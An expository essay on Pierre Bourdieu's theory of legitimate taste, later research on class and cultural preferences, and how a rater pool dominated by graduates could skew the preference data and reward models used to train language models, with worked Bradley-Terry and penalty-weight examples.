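# Bourdieu's legitimate taste and class skew in the human feedback that trains language models

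## Bourdieu's theory of taste and the use of ratings in training

Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) was a French sociologist who argued that the taste a society treats as simply good is mostly the taste of its dominant class. Schools teach it, critics and museums certify it, and the people who have it come to see it as natural good judgment. The theory is relevant to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them partly on people's preferences. Paid raters, most of whom hold degrees, read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. If Bourdieu was right about taste, the raters' choices should reflect the preferences of people with a particular schooling, and the model should learn those preferences.

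Few researchers have tested that link directly. Most of the evidence concerns only one half of it, so it helps to be precise about both what Bourdieu found and claimed and how training uses raters' choices.

### The French surveys

Bourdieu (1984) based the argument of *Distinction*, first published in French in 1979, on a questionnaire. After long preliminary interviews and observation, his researchers questioned 692 people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town in 1963. A second wave in 1967–68 brought the total to 1,217. Bourdieu wanted to compare small occupational groups, such as art dealers or secondary-school teachers, so he included more upper- and middle-class people, and fewer unskilled workers, than a representative sample would. He left out farmers and farm workers because a trial had shown that the questions did not suit them. The percentages therefore describe groups, and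 Bourdieu regarded figures for the whole sample as meaningless.

Twenty-five questions dealt with taste in furniture, clothes, meals for guests, singers, books, films, painting and music. Others covered income, qualifications and the occupations of the respondent's father and grandfather. The interviewers also noted the respondent's clothes, hair, accent and mistakes in grammar. For music, the interviewer read out sixteen works, from the *Blue Danube* to Pierre Boulez's *Le Marteau sans maître*, and asked which ones the respondent knew, who had composed them and which three the respondent liked best. Another question offered a choice of opinions, including "Classical music isn't for people like us" and "All music of quality interests me". For photography, the interviewer named twenty-one subjects, including a sunset, a first communion, a car crash and some cabbages, and asked whether a photographer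 would be likely to make a beautiful, interesting, meaningless or ugly picture of each.

The answers correlated most closely with education, then with family background. Among people with no more than a primary or basic vocational certificate, 67 percent could not name the composers of more than two of the sixteen works, compared with 7 percent of people with a university degree or better.

Bourdieu's questions about cinema are more telling than those about composers, because schools taught composers but not film. He gave respondents a list of twenty films. Only 5 percent of people with an elementary diploma could name at least four of the directors, against 22 percent of people with higher education. Having seen more films explains only a small part of this gap, since 22 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second had seen at least four. Memory does not account for the rest.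 Among people who had seen at least four of the films, 45 percent of those with only primary schooling could name four actors, and so could 47 percent of those with higher education. Schooling was associated with a habit of noticing who had made the film.

Bourdieu used people's choices of favourite works to distinguish three zones of taste, which he said correspond "roughly" to levels of education and to social classes. *Legitimate taste* is the taste for works that schools, critics and institutions endorse, such as Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* and *Art of Fugue*, Ravel's *Concerto for the Left Hand*, and the paintings of Breughel and Goya. *Middlebrow taste* covers the minor works of the major arts, such as Gershwin's *Rhapsody in Blue*, and the major works of the minor arts, such as the songs of Jacques Brel. *Popular taste* covers light music, songs without artistic pretension, such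 as Petula Clark's, and classical pieces that have lost their standing by becoming too well known, such as the *Blue Danube* and *La Traviata*. A work's zone therefore depends on its reputation and audience as well as its content, and it can change. Jazz, cinema and some kinds of song were gaining legitimacy when Bourdieu wrote.

The table gives the share of several occupational groups who put each work among their three favourites, in percent, from Bourdieu.

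| Group | *Well-Tempered Clavier* | *Rhapsody in Blue* | *Blue Danube* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical and commercial employees | 1 | 22 | 52 |
| Technicians | 10.5 | 42 | 21 |
| Industrial and commercial employers | 4 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| Professions | 15.5 | 19 | 15.5 |
| Secondary teachers | 31.5 | 12.5 | 4 |
| Higher-education teachers and art producers | 33.5 | 12 | 0 |

### Two kinds of capital

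The employers in the table belonged to the dominant class by any ordinary measure and owned more than the teachers, yet they chose Bach about as rarely as people from much lower classes. A theory that taste simply follows money cannot explain this.

Bourdieu argued that class position has two main sources. *Economic capital* is money and property. *Cultural capital* is education, knowledge, manner of speech and familiarity with valued culture, insofar as these bring social advantage. The book opens with a passage from a play by Paul Claudel in which a diligent pupil's learning belongs to him "as if it were a house, or money", and Bourdieu took the comparison seriously. Tony Bennett explains in his introduction to the 2010 edition that, like property, cultural capital can pass from parents to children, and that its owner can convert it into money, for example by using a degree to earn a salary,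 and convert money back into cultural capital.

Two people may have similar amounts of capital overall but quite different mixtures of it. In Bourdieu's statistical analysis of the answers about photographs, the main opposition within each class was between groups rich in culture but poor in money and groups rich in money but poor in culture. In the dominant class, university teachers and artists were at one end and employers at the other, with engineers and private-sector executives in between. Lower down, people in cultural occupations stood opposite small shopkeepers and office workers. Bourdieu also allowed for trajectory, meaning where a person's family had started.

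The phrase "the taste of the ruling class" can be misleading, because legitimate taste was strongest in the most educated part of the dominant class, which was not the richest part. A poorly paid graduate may have much more of it than a factory owner.

Bourdieu also had to explain how schooling can shape taste in subjects that no school teaches. He used the word *habitus* for the lasting habits of perception and judgement that people form through upbringing and schooling, mostly without noticing. In *Classes and Classifications*, the conclusion of the same book, Bourdieu (1979) made the stronger claim that these habits owe their force to the fact that they "function below the level of consciousness". The habits also carry over from one subject to another. Someone who has learned to tell painters' styles apart will, without any lessons in cinema, come out of a Western talking about its director.

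Among people with the same qualifications, social origin affected taste more the further a subject was from the most legitimate culture. It mattered more for clothes, furniture and food than for classical music. Bourdieu also observed that schools themselves rewarded the easy manner of people who had grown up among books and pictures, while those who had learned their culture from teachers risked looking pedantic.

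### Form and use

The answers about photographs show what these habits consist of. Bourdieu found that 51 percent of people with at most a primary certificate thought a first communion would make a beautiful photograph, compared with 7 percent of those with a *licence*, roughly a bachelor's degree. The pattern reversed for the bark of a tree: 15.5 percent of the least schooled group thought it would make a beautiful photograph, compared with 60.5 percent of those who had passed the *agrégation*, the competitive examination for teachers, or attended one of the elite colleges known as *grandes écoles*. That last group had only 71 people. In the same group, 25.5 percent thought a first communion would make a beautiful photograph, a higher share than among *licence* holders, which Bourdieu attributed to people asserting that any subject can be beautiful.

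In the preliminary interviews, the researchers showed people actual photographs, and their comments are more informative than the percentages. One picture was of an old woman's hands. A manual worker in Paris guessed that the woman had arthritis and said "I really feel sorry seeing that poor old woman's hands". An engineer called the photograph very beautiful, "the very symbol of toil", and thought of a servant in Flaubert. Manual workers thought a photograph of pebbles was a waste of film, and one called it "bourgeois photography".

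Bourdieu described the contrast as one between form and function. People with much cultural capital tended to judge how a thing was done and to compare it with other things of its kind. Working-class respondents judged what a picture showed and what it was for, and whether that was pleasant or decent. He contrasted this with the philosopher Immanuel Kant's view that a true judgement of beauty is disinterested, free of both sensory pleasure and concern with what is good. Working-class respondents reversed each of Kant's propositions without having heard of them. Their verdicts were also conditional, such as that a picture would do for the news or for showing to children. By Bourdieu's count, almost three-quarters of the judgements began with an "if".

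Bourdieu traced the difference to "distance from necessity". People who have never had to worry about the price of a meal are free to care about how it is presented, and he reported the same opposition in eating habits, between cheap, filling food and food served with attention to manner. In his account, a life of ease trains a person to set usefulness aside, and long schooling, with its exercises done for their own sake, reinforces the habit. This is the most speculative part of his argument, because the survey recorded tastes and qualifications but did not follow anyone through childhood to observe how their tastes formed.

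### Deference, and taking a ranking for nature

Bourdieu argued that people rank the tastes of different classes, and that those with the lower-ranked tastes largely accept the ranking. This creates a problem of legitimacy that differences in taste alone would not.

*Cultural goodwill* is Bourdieu's term for the deference that people in the middle of the class structure show to a high culture they have not fully acquired. He saw it in responses to a night photograph of the gas refinery at Lacq, in south-western France. Manual workers could not tell what it was and, after some hesitation, mostly admitted this. Small shopkeepers and craftsmen tended to dismiss it. Office workers and junior executives were just as puzzled, but Bourdieu noted that they were less ready than the workers to admit it and less ready than the shopkeepers to reject the picture. One clerical worker liked it "as a photo"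 because "they're just lines", which is close to what an art critic would say.

Deference extended beyond the middle classes. When asked about painting, 62 percent of working-class respondents, 56 percent of middle-class respondents and 31 percent of upper-class respondents chose the statement that paintings are nice but difficult and that they did not know enough to talk about them. Almost all the farmers Bourdieu dropped from the survey had also recognised the standing of a culture they took no part in. Bourdieu acknowledged that asking people about painting makes it an issue for some who might otherwise never think of it, so some of the deference may have been a response to the interview.

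*Misrecognition* means mistaking a socially produced ranking for a natural or neutral one. Bourdieu found a clear example in the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote that modern art divides the public into people who possess "an organ of understanding" and people who lack it. According to Bourdieu, nobody has such an organ. People who absorbed high culture at home have forgotten learning it, so their competence seems like a gift both to them and to everyone else.

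Bourdieu's evidence that taste is a product of training rather than a natural gift comes partly from history. Drawing on the art historian Michael Baxandall, he pointed out that the patrons of fifteenth-century Italian painters judged pictures as merchants would, partly by the cost of the colours, and ranked gold and ultramarine highest. Looking at pictures for their form alone came later. This is good evidence that standards of taste change and that people learn them. It is weaker evidence on whether trained viewers see something in a Rembrandt that untrained viewers miss, and Bourdieu said less about that question than his readers tend to assume.

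### What the claim covers

The claim that legitimate taste reflects the dominant class is partly a finding and partly an interpretation of that finding. Bourdieu's survey found that preferences endorsed by schools and museums became more common as education rose, with family background adding to the effect. He interpreted this endorsement as helping to justify social differences, because a taste that takes years of schooling and leisure to acquire passes for personal merit. The survey supports the finding well for France in the 1960s, but it cannot settle the interpretation by itself, since the percentages would be the same if schooling simply made people better judges of music. Bourdieu himself wrote that a sociologist who has established a correlation has "explained nothing and understood nothing" until it is clear what each of the two terms stands for.

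Bourdieu wanted to explain who comes to admire legitimate works, such as Bach's, and what that admiration does for their standing. He did not claim that these works are bad or that all works are equally good, and Bach may be as great as his admirers think. Bourdieu wrote that his description of the two ways of looking "does not mean that one has to subscribe to aesthetic relativism". He also warned against treating working-class taste as a complete rival aesthetic.

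Bourdieu held that art serves to legitimate social differences "consciously and deliberately or not". A preference can set people apart without anyone intending it to, and he did not say that an elite plots to impose its preferences. The sociologist David Gartman (2016), in *Culture as class symbolization or mass reification*, credits him with taking the analysis of culture beyond conspiracy, to a structure that works "behind the backs of individuals". But Gartman thinks this gain did not make up for what Bourdieu lost sight of, which was that people can change the class system as well as reproduce it, and that culture hides class relations instead of displaying them. The first objection has some force, because a theory of unconscious habit has trouble explaining why people ever rebel in their tastes, but it does not change the survey results.

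The claim is also about groups, whose tastes overlap considerably. Even among university teachers and artists, two-thirds did not name the *Well-Tempered Clavier* among their three favourites. Knowing someone's degree makes it easier to guess their taste, but the guess can still be wrong.

In the preface to the English edition, Bourdieu conceded that the Parisian upper bourgeoisie, with its inheritance from the royal court, had no equal elsewhere "at least for the arrogance of its cultural judgements". He still thought his model applied to every stratified society, provided the particular markers could vary. For example, shops on Fifth Avenue used French words for the same purpose that shops in Paris used English ones. A French survey could not show that the model held elsewhere, and sociologists in other countries have since tested it.

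### From a rater's choice to a trained model

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a very large collection of writing which words are likely to follow which. The resulting model is fluent but reproduces whatever patterns the collection held, including unpleasant ones. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. Raters compare or rank several outputs by some criterion. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority rule. The developer then builds a *reward model*, a second model that can score any answer, and finally uses those scores to adjust the language model.

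Suppose a user asks for a few lines to put in a colleague's retirement card. The model produces answer A, which is restrained and unrhymed, and answer B, which rhymes and has a joke about golf. A rater picks A. The developer records the request, the chosen answer and the rejected one, and a large collection of such records is called *preference data*. In this simplest format, the record doesn't include the rater's reasons or any conditions on the choice. A rater who would choose B if the colleague is a friend still has to pick one answer without stating that condition.

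To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives the probability that a rater chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that a rater will choose A is one half. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is about 0.73, and if A scores two points more, it is about 0.88. The gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose A, so adding ten points to every answer does not change the probabilities.

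The developer starts with a reward model that assigns more or less arbitrary scores, then adjusts it, record by record, to make the raters' actual choices more probable under the formula. The adjustments minimise a penalty, −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over the preference data. If the reward model gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.88, the penalty for that record is about 0.13. If the rater had picked the other answer, the penalty would have been about 2.13, and the correction larger. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, by their resemblance to answers that raters liked or disliked.

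Suppose seven in ten raters prefer the restrained card to the rhyming one. The best-fitting gap between the two cards' scores is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether every rater leans slightly towards restraint or 70 percent would always choose it and 30 percent never would. A standard reward model gives each answer one score and doesn't record whose preference that score reflects. Suppose also that the *target population*, the people whose preferences the developer means to represent, would split evenly between the cards. The right gap would then be zero, so the entire 0.85 would be *skew*, the difference between the preferences of the rater pool and those of the target population. The reward model contains no information that identifies it as skew.

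In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If this went on without restraint, the language model would drift towards strange text that happens to score well, because a reward model is reliable only for text somewhat like the text that raters judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The training aims to make the following as large as possible, on average over the model's answers:

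r(answer) − β × log(π(answer)/π₀(answer))

Here π(answer) is the probability the model now gives to an answer, π₀(answer) is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The exact solution makes π(answer) proportional to π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β), which multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score.

If the model at first writes each of the two cards half the time, then with β at 1 the trained model would write the restrained card 70 percent of the time, which matches the split among the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of the restrained card become (0.7/0.3) to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to one. The model would almost never write the rhyming card, although three raters in ten preferred it. Real models are unlikely to match these exact figures, because they choose among an enormous number of possible answers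 and training stops well short of the ideal solution. But in general, when the penalty is weak, a moderate majority preference among raters can lead the model to write almost nothing but the kind of answer the majority prefers.

The same arithmetic applies whatever a rater's choice represents. Coyne points out that developers seldom say whether they treat that choice as a guess at what the developer would have chosen, as evidence of how good the answer is, or as something like a vote on behalf of the public. A skew towards graduates' taste would be harmless if raters were guessing the developer's choice and the developer shared that taste, but if they were voting for the public, it would make them an unrepresentative electorate.

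Two variants of the procedure are common. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the same kind of preference data, without a separate reward model. Feedback from AI judges replaces the human rater with another language model, often guided by written principles, so the new model is trained on preferences that come from the judge's own training and instructions.

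## Tests of the link between class and taste since 1979

Later researchers have separately tested two of Bourdieu's claims, that class predicts what people like and that people of all classes agree on which tastes rank high. Either could be true without the other. A bus driver who loves heavy metal and has never sat through an opera may still know that opera has more prestige. The evidence for a shared ranking is stronger, at least in the rich countries where most of the research took place. Education still predicts taste, but well-educated people no longer confine themselves to prestigious works.

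### From snobs to omnivores

Peterson and Kern (1996), in *Changing Highbrow Taste*, used two national surveys carried out by the US Census Bureau in 1982 and 1992. Respondents picked the kinds of music they liked from a list and then named their favourite. Peterson and Kern classed respondents as "highbrow" if they liked both classical music and opera and named one of the two as their favourite. Of 11,321 respondents, 354 qualified. Peterson and Kern also counted how many of five "lowbrow" kinds of music (country, bluegrass, gospel, rock and blues) and three "middlebrow" kinds (easy listening, Broadway musicals and big band) each respondent liked.

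A strict snob would like none of the eight non-elite kinds of music, and Peterson and Kern found ten such people in 1982 and three in 1992. Between those years, the average number of lowbrow kinds that highbrows liked rose from 1.74 to 2.23, while the average for everyone else rose from 1.80 to 2.07. On a longer list of seventeen non-elite kinds in the 1992 survey, highbrows liked an average of 7.49 and other people 4.84. Peterson and Kern called people with this breadth of taste *omnivores*. Younger, more open highbrows were replacing older ones, and highbrows of all ages had also broadened their tastes.

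Peterson and Kern identified highbrows by their taste, which weakens the study as a test of class. The highbrows had about two more years of schooling than others and about $5,000 more in annual family income, but the 1992 survey did not ask about occupation. Peterson and Kern acknowledged that two surveys cannot establish a long-term trend.

Peterson and Kern were more careful than the sociologists who took the omnivore as a refutation of Bourdieu. They described omnivores as open to appreciating everything, not as liking everything. They suggested that an omnivore listens to country music with some knowledge of its history and great performers, unlike a devoted fan, who identifies with it. This is close to the attention to form that Bourdieu found among educated people in France, applied to a wider range of things.

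### Class, status or education

Chan and Goldthorpe (2007), in *Class and Status*, argued that researchers had conflated class with status. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they used *class* for a person's position in the labour market, such as employer, salaried professional or wage worker, and *status* for the social honour that goes with that position. Assuming that close friends treat each other as equals, they compared the occupations of people's friends across 31 occupational groups and placed groups with similar friends close together on a status scale. Doctors, solicitors and other higher professionals ranked at the top and labourers at the bottom. Filing clerks ranked above works managers, although the managers belong to a more advantaged class.

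Chan and Goldthorpe then analysed responses from 3,819 people aged 20 to 64 in a 2001 survey of arts participation in England. They found no elite that consumed high culture and rejected popular culture. In music, omnivores listened to classical music, opera and jazz, and to as much pop and rock as people who listened only to pop and rock. Class made little difference in music, theatre or the visual arts once they had allowed for status, education and income, but status had a clear effect in all three. For example, a childless 40-year-old woman in London at the top of the status scale was 23 to 26 percentage points more likely to be an omnivore in theatre, dance and cinema than one at the bottom.

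Education mattered even more than status. Chan and Goldthorpe estimated that people with a degree had about eleven times the odds of being musical omnivores, rather than listening only to popular genres, as people with no qualifications. People at the top of the status scale had a little over three times the odds of people at the bottom. Chan and Goldthorpe doubted that the whole effect of education reflects social position, because qualifications may partly measure how easily a person processes complex information. Their survey could not separate the two explanations.

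Researchers in Chan's 2010 volume on Britain, the United States, Chile, France, Hungary and the Netherlands also found that status mattered more than class. In their study of music, however, Chan and Goldthorpe did not consider the effect of status "overwhelmingly strong", according to CultureCase (2014), a digest of research on the arts.

These results damage Bourdieu's theory less than they seem to, because the theory already counts cultural capital as part of class. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to call the gap between teachers and works managers a class difference. The English data do, however, count against the idea of a dominant class that shuns popular culture. They also suggest that income is a poor guide to taste, since it had a significant effect only for theatre, dance and cinema.

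Tony Bennett, Mike Savage and colleagues came closer to repeating Bourdieu's study in *Culture, Class, Distinction* (2009). They surveyed a main sample of 1,564 people in Britain in 2003 and 2004 about what they liked, knew and took part in, and mapped the answers with a statistical method like Bourdieu's. The main division was between people who took part in many cultural activities and people who took part in few, and it followed education and occupation. The second followed age, with younger people drawn to newer and more commercial forms. Class still shaped cultural life in Britain, but it affected how much people took part more than whether they preferred Bach or pop.

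### New forms of cultural capital

In *Culture and Inequality*, a review of the field, Lizardo describes a study by Clayton Childress and colleagues (2021) in which higher-status people were open to many genres but selective about particular artists, films and shows. Someone might say they like rap, but only like rappers considered innovative. Childress and colleagues linked openness to genres mainly with family upbringing, and selectiveness about particular works mainly with schooling. The link between selectiveness and schooling is more relevant to raters, because they judge particular answers rather than genres.

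O'Brien and Ianni (2022), in *New forms of distinction*, found a similar mixture of openness and selectiveness in interviews with 203 people in British cultural jobs. Most of them disliked snobbery, and several disliked the phrase "good taste", yet 117 thought other people would say they had it. A museum worker in her twenties said that someone could love music she hated and still have good taste if they had explored the alternatives. In her view, people with bad taste "just listen to Kiss FM" or a mainstream Radio 1 show and look no further. She judged taste by knowledge and commitment, which take time and confidence to acquire.

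O'Brien and Ianni found no clear difference between interviewees from working-class and middle-class families, which suggests that people can learn this way of talking about culture at university or at work. But 72 percent of the interviewees came from professional or managerial families, and nearly all had degrees. O'Brien and Ianni also interviewed nobody outside cultural occupations, so their evidence cannot show how much cultural workers differ from the public in these attitudes.

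Rushton, who came to arts policy from economics, asks in *Reckoning with Pierre Bourdieu and Cultural Policy* what evidence could ever prove Bourdieu wrong. If elites avoid junk films, the theory seems confirmed, but if they watch junk films, a defender can reply that elites are snobbish about those too. This is a fair complaint about loose versions of the theory, but it has less force against the work of Childress and colleagues, who could have found no link between schooling and selectiveness.

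### Whether people share a ranking

Jæger and Larsen (2024), in *From Metallica to Mozart*, tested the second claim directly. In autumn 2022 they surveyed a representative sample of Danish adults, of whom 2,697 gave complete answers. The questionnaire listed 60 activities, ten each in music, food, performing arts, leisure, sport and literature. Respondents rated each activity from 1, if they associated it with people at the bottom of society, to 10, if they associated it with people at the top. Opera and classical music averaged around 7 or more, jazz 6.2, rock and pop 5.4, and heavy metal and rap less than 4.5. Among foods, caviar and oysters were rated highest, and chicken nuggets and cheeseburgers lowest.

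People with and without degrees ranked the activities in almost the same order, as did people with high and low incomes and people who placed themselves high and low in society. People who went to rap concerts or amusement parks did not rank activities differently from those who went to the opera. Graduates did, however, rate highbrow activities higher and lowbrow ones lower than non-graduates did.

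People can agree about who likes opera without thinking that opera is better. A respondent might give it an 8 simply from having noticed who goes. Jæger and Larsen wrote that their question did not capture whether people consider some activities superior. Lizardo interprets the Danish research as showing that people of lower standing recognise high culture as more legitimate, which would be a form of cultural goodwill, but answers to that question can't establish this. Better evidence for his reading comes from the United States, where Childress and colleagues asked about "artistic respectability". Classical music ranked near the top and heavy metal near the bottom, and Larsen and Jæger (2026) report in *Dissecting Taste Distinction* that people in different social positions shared the ranking.

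### What a person's tastes make others think

Larsen and Jæger then tested whether the ranking affects how people judge one another. In October 2023 they showed 5,162 Danish adults descriptions of invented 38-year-olds. Each description gave a name, an occupation, the father's occupation, a place of residence and one taste from each of the six areas. The tastes were drawn at random from those that Danes had rated high, middling or low. Each participant saw three pairs of descriptions, side by side, and rated each person from 1 to 11 on position in society, earnings, respect, being cultured and being "fun to talk to at a party". Pairing tastes with jobs at random let the experiment isolate the effect of the tastes.

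Each additional high-ranking taste raised a person's perceived position in society by 0.06 points and their score for being cultured by 0.14, but lowered their score as party company by 0.04. The table shows the effect in each area of having a high-ranking taste instead of a low-ranking one, such as opera or classical music instead of heavy metal or rap.

| Area of taste | Position in society | Cultured | Fun at a party |
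|---|---|---|---|
| Music | +0.07 | +0.27 | −0.18 |
| Food | +0.26 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Performing arts | +0.02 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Leisure | +0.05 | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Sport | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Literature | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.02 |

Music and food had the strongest effects overall. Larsen and Jæger suspect that a taste for caviar suggests money, while a taste for opera suggests refinement. Opera had no effect on perceived earnings, which fits Bourdieu's separation of cultural from economic capital. Literature, the area closest to what a chatbot writes, made people seem more cultured but had little other effect.

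All these effects are small on an eleven-point scale. Occupation accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in position, earnings and respect that Larsen and Jæger could explain. Tastes accounted for 31 percent of the explained variation in being cultured and 38 percent in being good company. The result for being cultured is unsurprising, because liking opera is part of what many people mean by the word. The penalty at parties is more informative, because it shows that people can recognise a taste as high-ranking without deferring to it, and can even hold it against the person who has it.

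In Denmark the effects did not vary systematically with the participants' own social position. Evaluators' backgrounds did matter in an American experiment on gatekeeping by Nichols (2023), described by Lizardo, in which graduates assessed invented college applicants. Highbrow activities such as playing in an orchestra improved an applicant's chances with evaluators who had elite degrees and made no difference with those who had other degrees. The contrast may be due to the tasks, since the Danes were describing how a stranger came across, while the Americans were deciding whom to recommend. If so, people from different backgrounds may agree about what ranks high but reward different things when they have to choose.

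### Outside France

The best-known comparison of France with another country is Michèle Lamont's *Money, Morals, and Manners* (1992). Lamont asked 160 upper-middle-class men in and around Paris, Clermont-Ferrand, New York and Indianapolis whom they looked up to and looked down on. The French more often judged others by their culture and refinement, and the Americans by their worldly success. Men in both countries cared about moral character. Lamont's results suggest that Bourdieu's Parisians gave taste unusual weight, though interviews with successful men cannot show how much taste matters to anyone else. Later American experiments, including Nichols's, indicate that taste matters more in the United States than Lamont's American interviewees implied.

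The tastes that mark class vary too. In *Distinction in China*, Li argues that foreign music has become a form of cultural capital in China's most developed megacities, based on a survey of 1,048 people and interviews with 21. Jæger and Larsen note that rankings of musical genres are similar in Denmark, the United States, Poland and Japan, but that researchers know little about cultural hierarchies outside the richer countries. Lizardo considers the broad outlines of Bourdieu's model settled, but says the field has neglected some groups, including the working class and ethnic minorities.

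Bourdieu's French markers, such as a preference for the *Art of Fugue*, are therefore a poor guide to the taste of a rater in another country today. A degree is a better clue, but what it indicates about taste also depends on the country and what its schools teach. The large surveys are also limited as evidence about raters because they covered genres and activities, not choices between two pieces of writing.

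## What the theory predicts about a pool of raters

Bourdieu's respondents gave opinions on pictures and music, whereas raters choose between pieces of text, for pay and usually under instructions. Applying his theory to raters takes some inference, and if the inference is loose enough, any result will seem to confirm the theory. Each prediction below therefore comes with a result that would count against it.

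### Five predictions

1. Raters with more cultural capital will favour restraint and attention to form, and other raters will favour accessible and agreeable text. This extends the contrast between form and function from photographs to writing. Bourdieu thought the contrast ran through cooking, clothing and decoration as well, so there is no obvious reason for it to stop at a chatbot's answers. It would count against the prediction if raters with and without degrees made the same choices between answers that differed in manner but not in content, when the question was which one they would rather receive.

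2. Raters outside the educated elite will still pick the legitimate option when the question is which answer is "better". This is cultural goodwill. A French poll of 1969 on literary prizes shows how strong it can be. Among people who gave an opinion, 78 percent of those with only primary education agreed that the major prizes generally go to very good books, compared with 37 percent of those with higher education. Yet 68 percent of the first group could not name any prizes. It would count against the prediction if raters without much schooling simply called "better" whatever they liked.

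3. People with training in a field will agree with one another more than outsiders do. Bourdieu compared taste to a code that people mostly learn through contact with works of art, "without explicit rules or criteria", and he thought that even professional valuers seldom spell out their criteria. Trained raters should therefore agree without being able to say exactly why. He also thought that cultured groups fight over what counts as good art, so the prediction applies to people with similar training and not to all experts. It would fail if outsiders agreed with one another just as much.

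4. Screening raters for quality will select people who share the designers' taste. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, note that language researchers commonly admit only workers who pass an initial quiz or do well on test items hidden among the real ones. If the items have a right answer, they test care and knowledge. If they concern tone or style, they test agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. The prediction would fail if the people who passed had the same education and tastes as those who did not.

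5. Developers, raters and users will take the resulting style for neutral quality. This is misrecognition. It would count against the prediction if they readily described the style as the taste of educated people.

The fifth prediction is the hardest to test. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the assumptions that developers inherited from earlier fields, including that a higher reward always corresponds to better behaviour. This assumption is reasonable when the goal is to use as little energy as possible, but less so when a single score has to represent the wishes of many people. A developer who reports a higher score as higher quality may be making the mistake Bourdieu described, or may know whose preferences the score reflects and not have said so. Researchers would have to ask developers what they think the score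 means, because technical documents alone can't show which is true.

There is some evidence that a filter that sounds purely technical can change what a model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. But the theory predicts whom such a filter removes, and these figures do not show whether the inconsistent raters had less schooling or different tastes.

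### Liking an answer and calling it better

Popular taste would lead a rater without a degree to pick a plain, friendly answer over a formal one, while deference, or cultural goodwill, would lead the same rater to pick the formal one. A defender of the theory can therefore explain either choice, which would justify Rushton's complaint that no evidence could ever prove Bourdieu wrong.

Researchers can distinguish popular taste from deference by deciding in advance which question raters will answer. Asking which answer a rater would rather receive tests for popular taste, and asking which is better written tests for deference. Some of the manual workers Bourdieu interviewed easily separated what they liked from what they considered beautiful. They agreed that an art photograph was beautiful but added that it was "not my cup of tea". Larsen and Jæger's Danish experiment found a similar split,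 with high-ranking tastes making a person seem more cultured but worse company at a party.

Actual rating tasks often blur the difference between what raters like and what they think deserves a higher mark. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, but the scale ran from "A much better" to "B much better", so some may have reported their own preference and others their judgment of quality. "Helpful", one of the most common criteria, is also ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If people with different schooling tend to read the word differently, their choices will differ even when they want the same things from an answer.

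Small changes in how researchers ask a question can also affect the answers. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters labelled tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Raters who saw the two labels on separate screens applied each label more often than those who saw them together. People often form an opinion only when someone asks for it, so the wording and layout of the question affect that opinion.

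The most informative design would show the same raters the same pairs of answers and ask both which answer is better and which they would rather receive. If Bourdieu was right, raters without degrees should choose the formal answer more often when judging quality than when saying what they would like to receive. Graduates should show a smaller difference, because they have learned to like what they rate highly. An equally large difference in both groups, or no difference in either, would count against the theory.

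Researchers also have to establish beforehand which answer is the legitimate one. Formality is only a rough guide, because many editors teach that good writing is plain, and research on omnivores showed that educated people often enjoy popular things in a knowing way. Larsen and Jæger handled a similar problem by surveying Danes about the rank of each taste, then registering their hypotheses before the experiment. A study of raters could likewise ask a separate group which of two styles has more prestige.

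### How a skewed pool changes a model

Suppose raters choose between a formal answer and a plain one with the same content. Degree holders choose the formal one 70 percent of the time, and other people choose it 40 percent of the time. Degree holders make up 84 percent of the rater pool but only 42 percent of the target population. The 84 percent comes from a real group of raters, but the 70 and 40 percent are invented.

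In the pool, A wins 0.84 × 0.70 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 65.2 percent of comparisons. In the population it would win 0.42 × 0.70 + 0.58 × 0.40 = 52.6 percent. The skew is the difference, 12.6 percentage points. It equals the excess share of degree holders in the pool (42 points) multiplied by the difference in how often degree holders and other people choose A (30 points), so if either is zero there is no skew. Similarly, Eckman and colleagues say that bias arises in surveys and rating tasks generally when the characteristics that lead people to take part also affect their answers.

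Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the two answers is log(0.652/0.348), or 0.628, in the pool and log(0.526/0.474), or 0.104, in the population. The table shows how often a fully trained model would write A if it started out writing each answer half the time.

| | Trained on the rater pool | Trained on the population |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices won by A | 65.2% | 52.6% |
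| Reward gap | 0.628 | 0.104 |
| Model writes A, penalty weight 1 | 65.2% | 52.6% |
| Model writes A, penalty weight 0.1 | 99.8% | 74% |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, a difference of about 13 points between the raters and the population becomes a difference of about 26 points between the models. A model trained on the population's feedback would write the plain answer about one time in four, while a model trained on the pool's feedback would write it about one time in 500.

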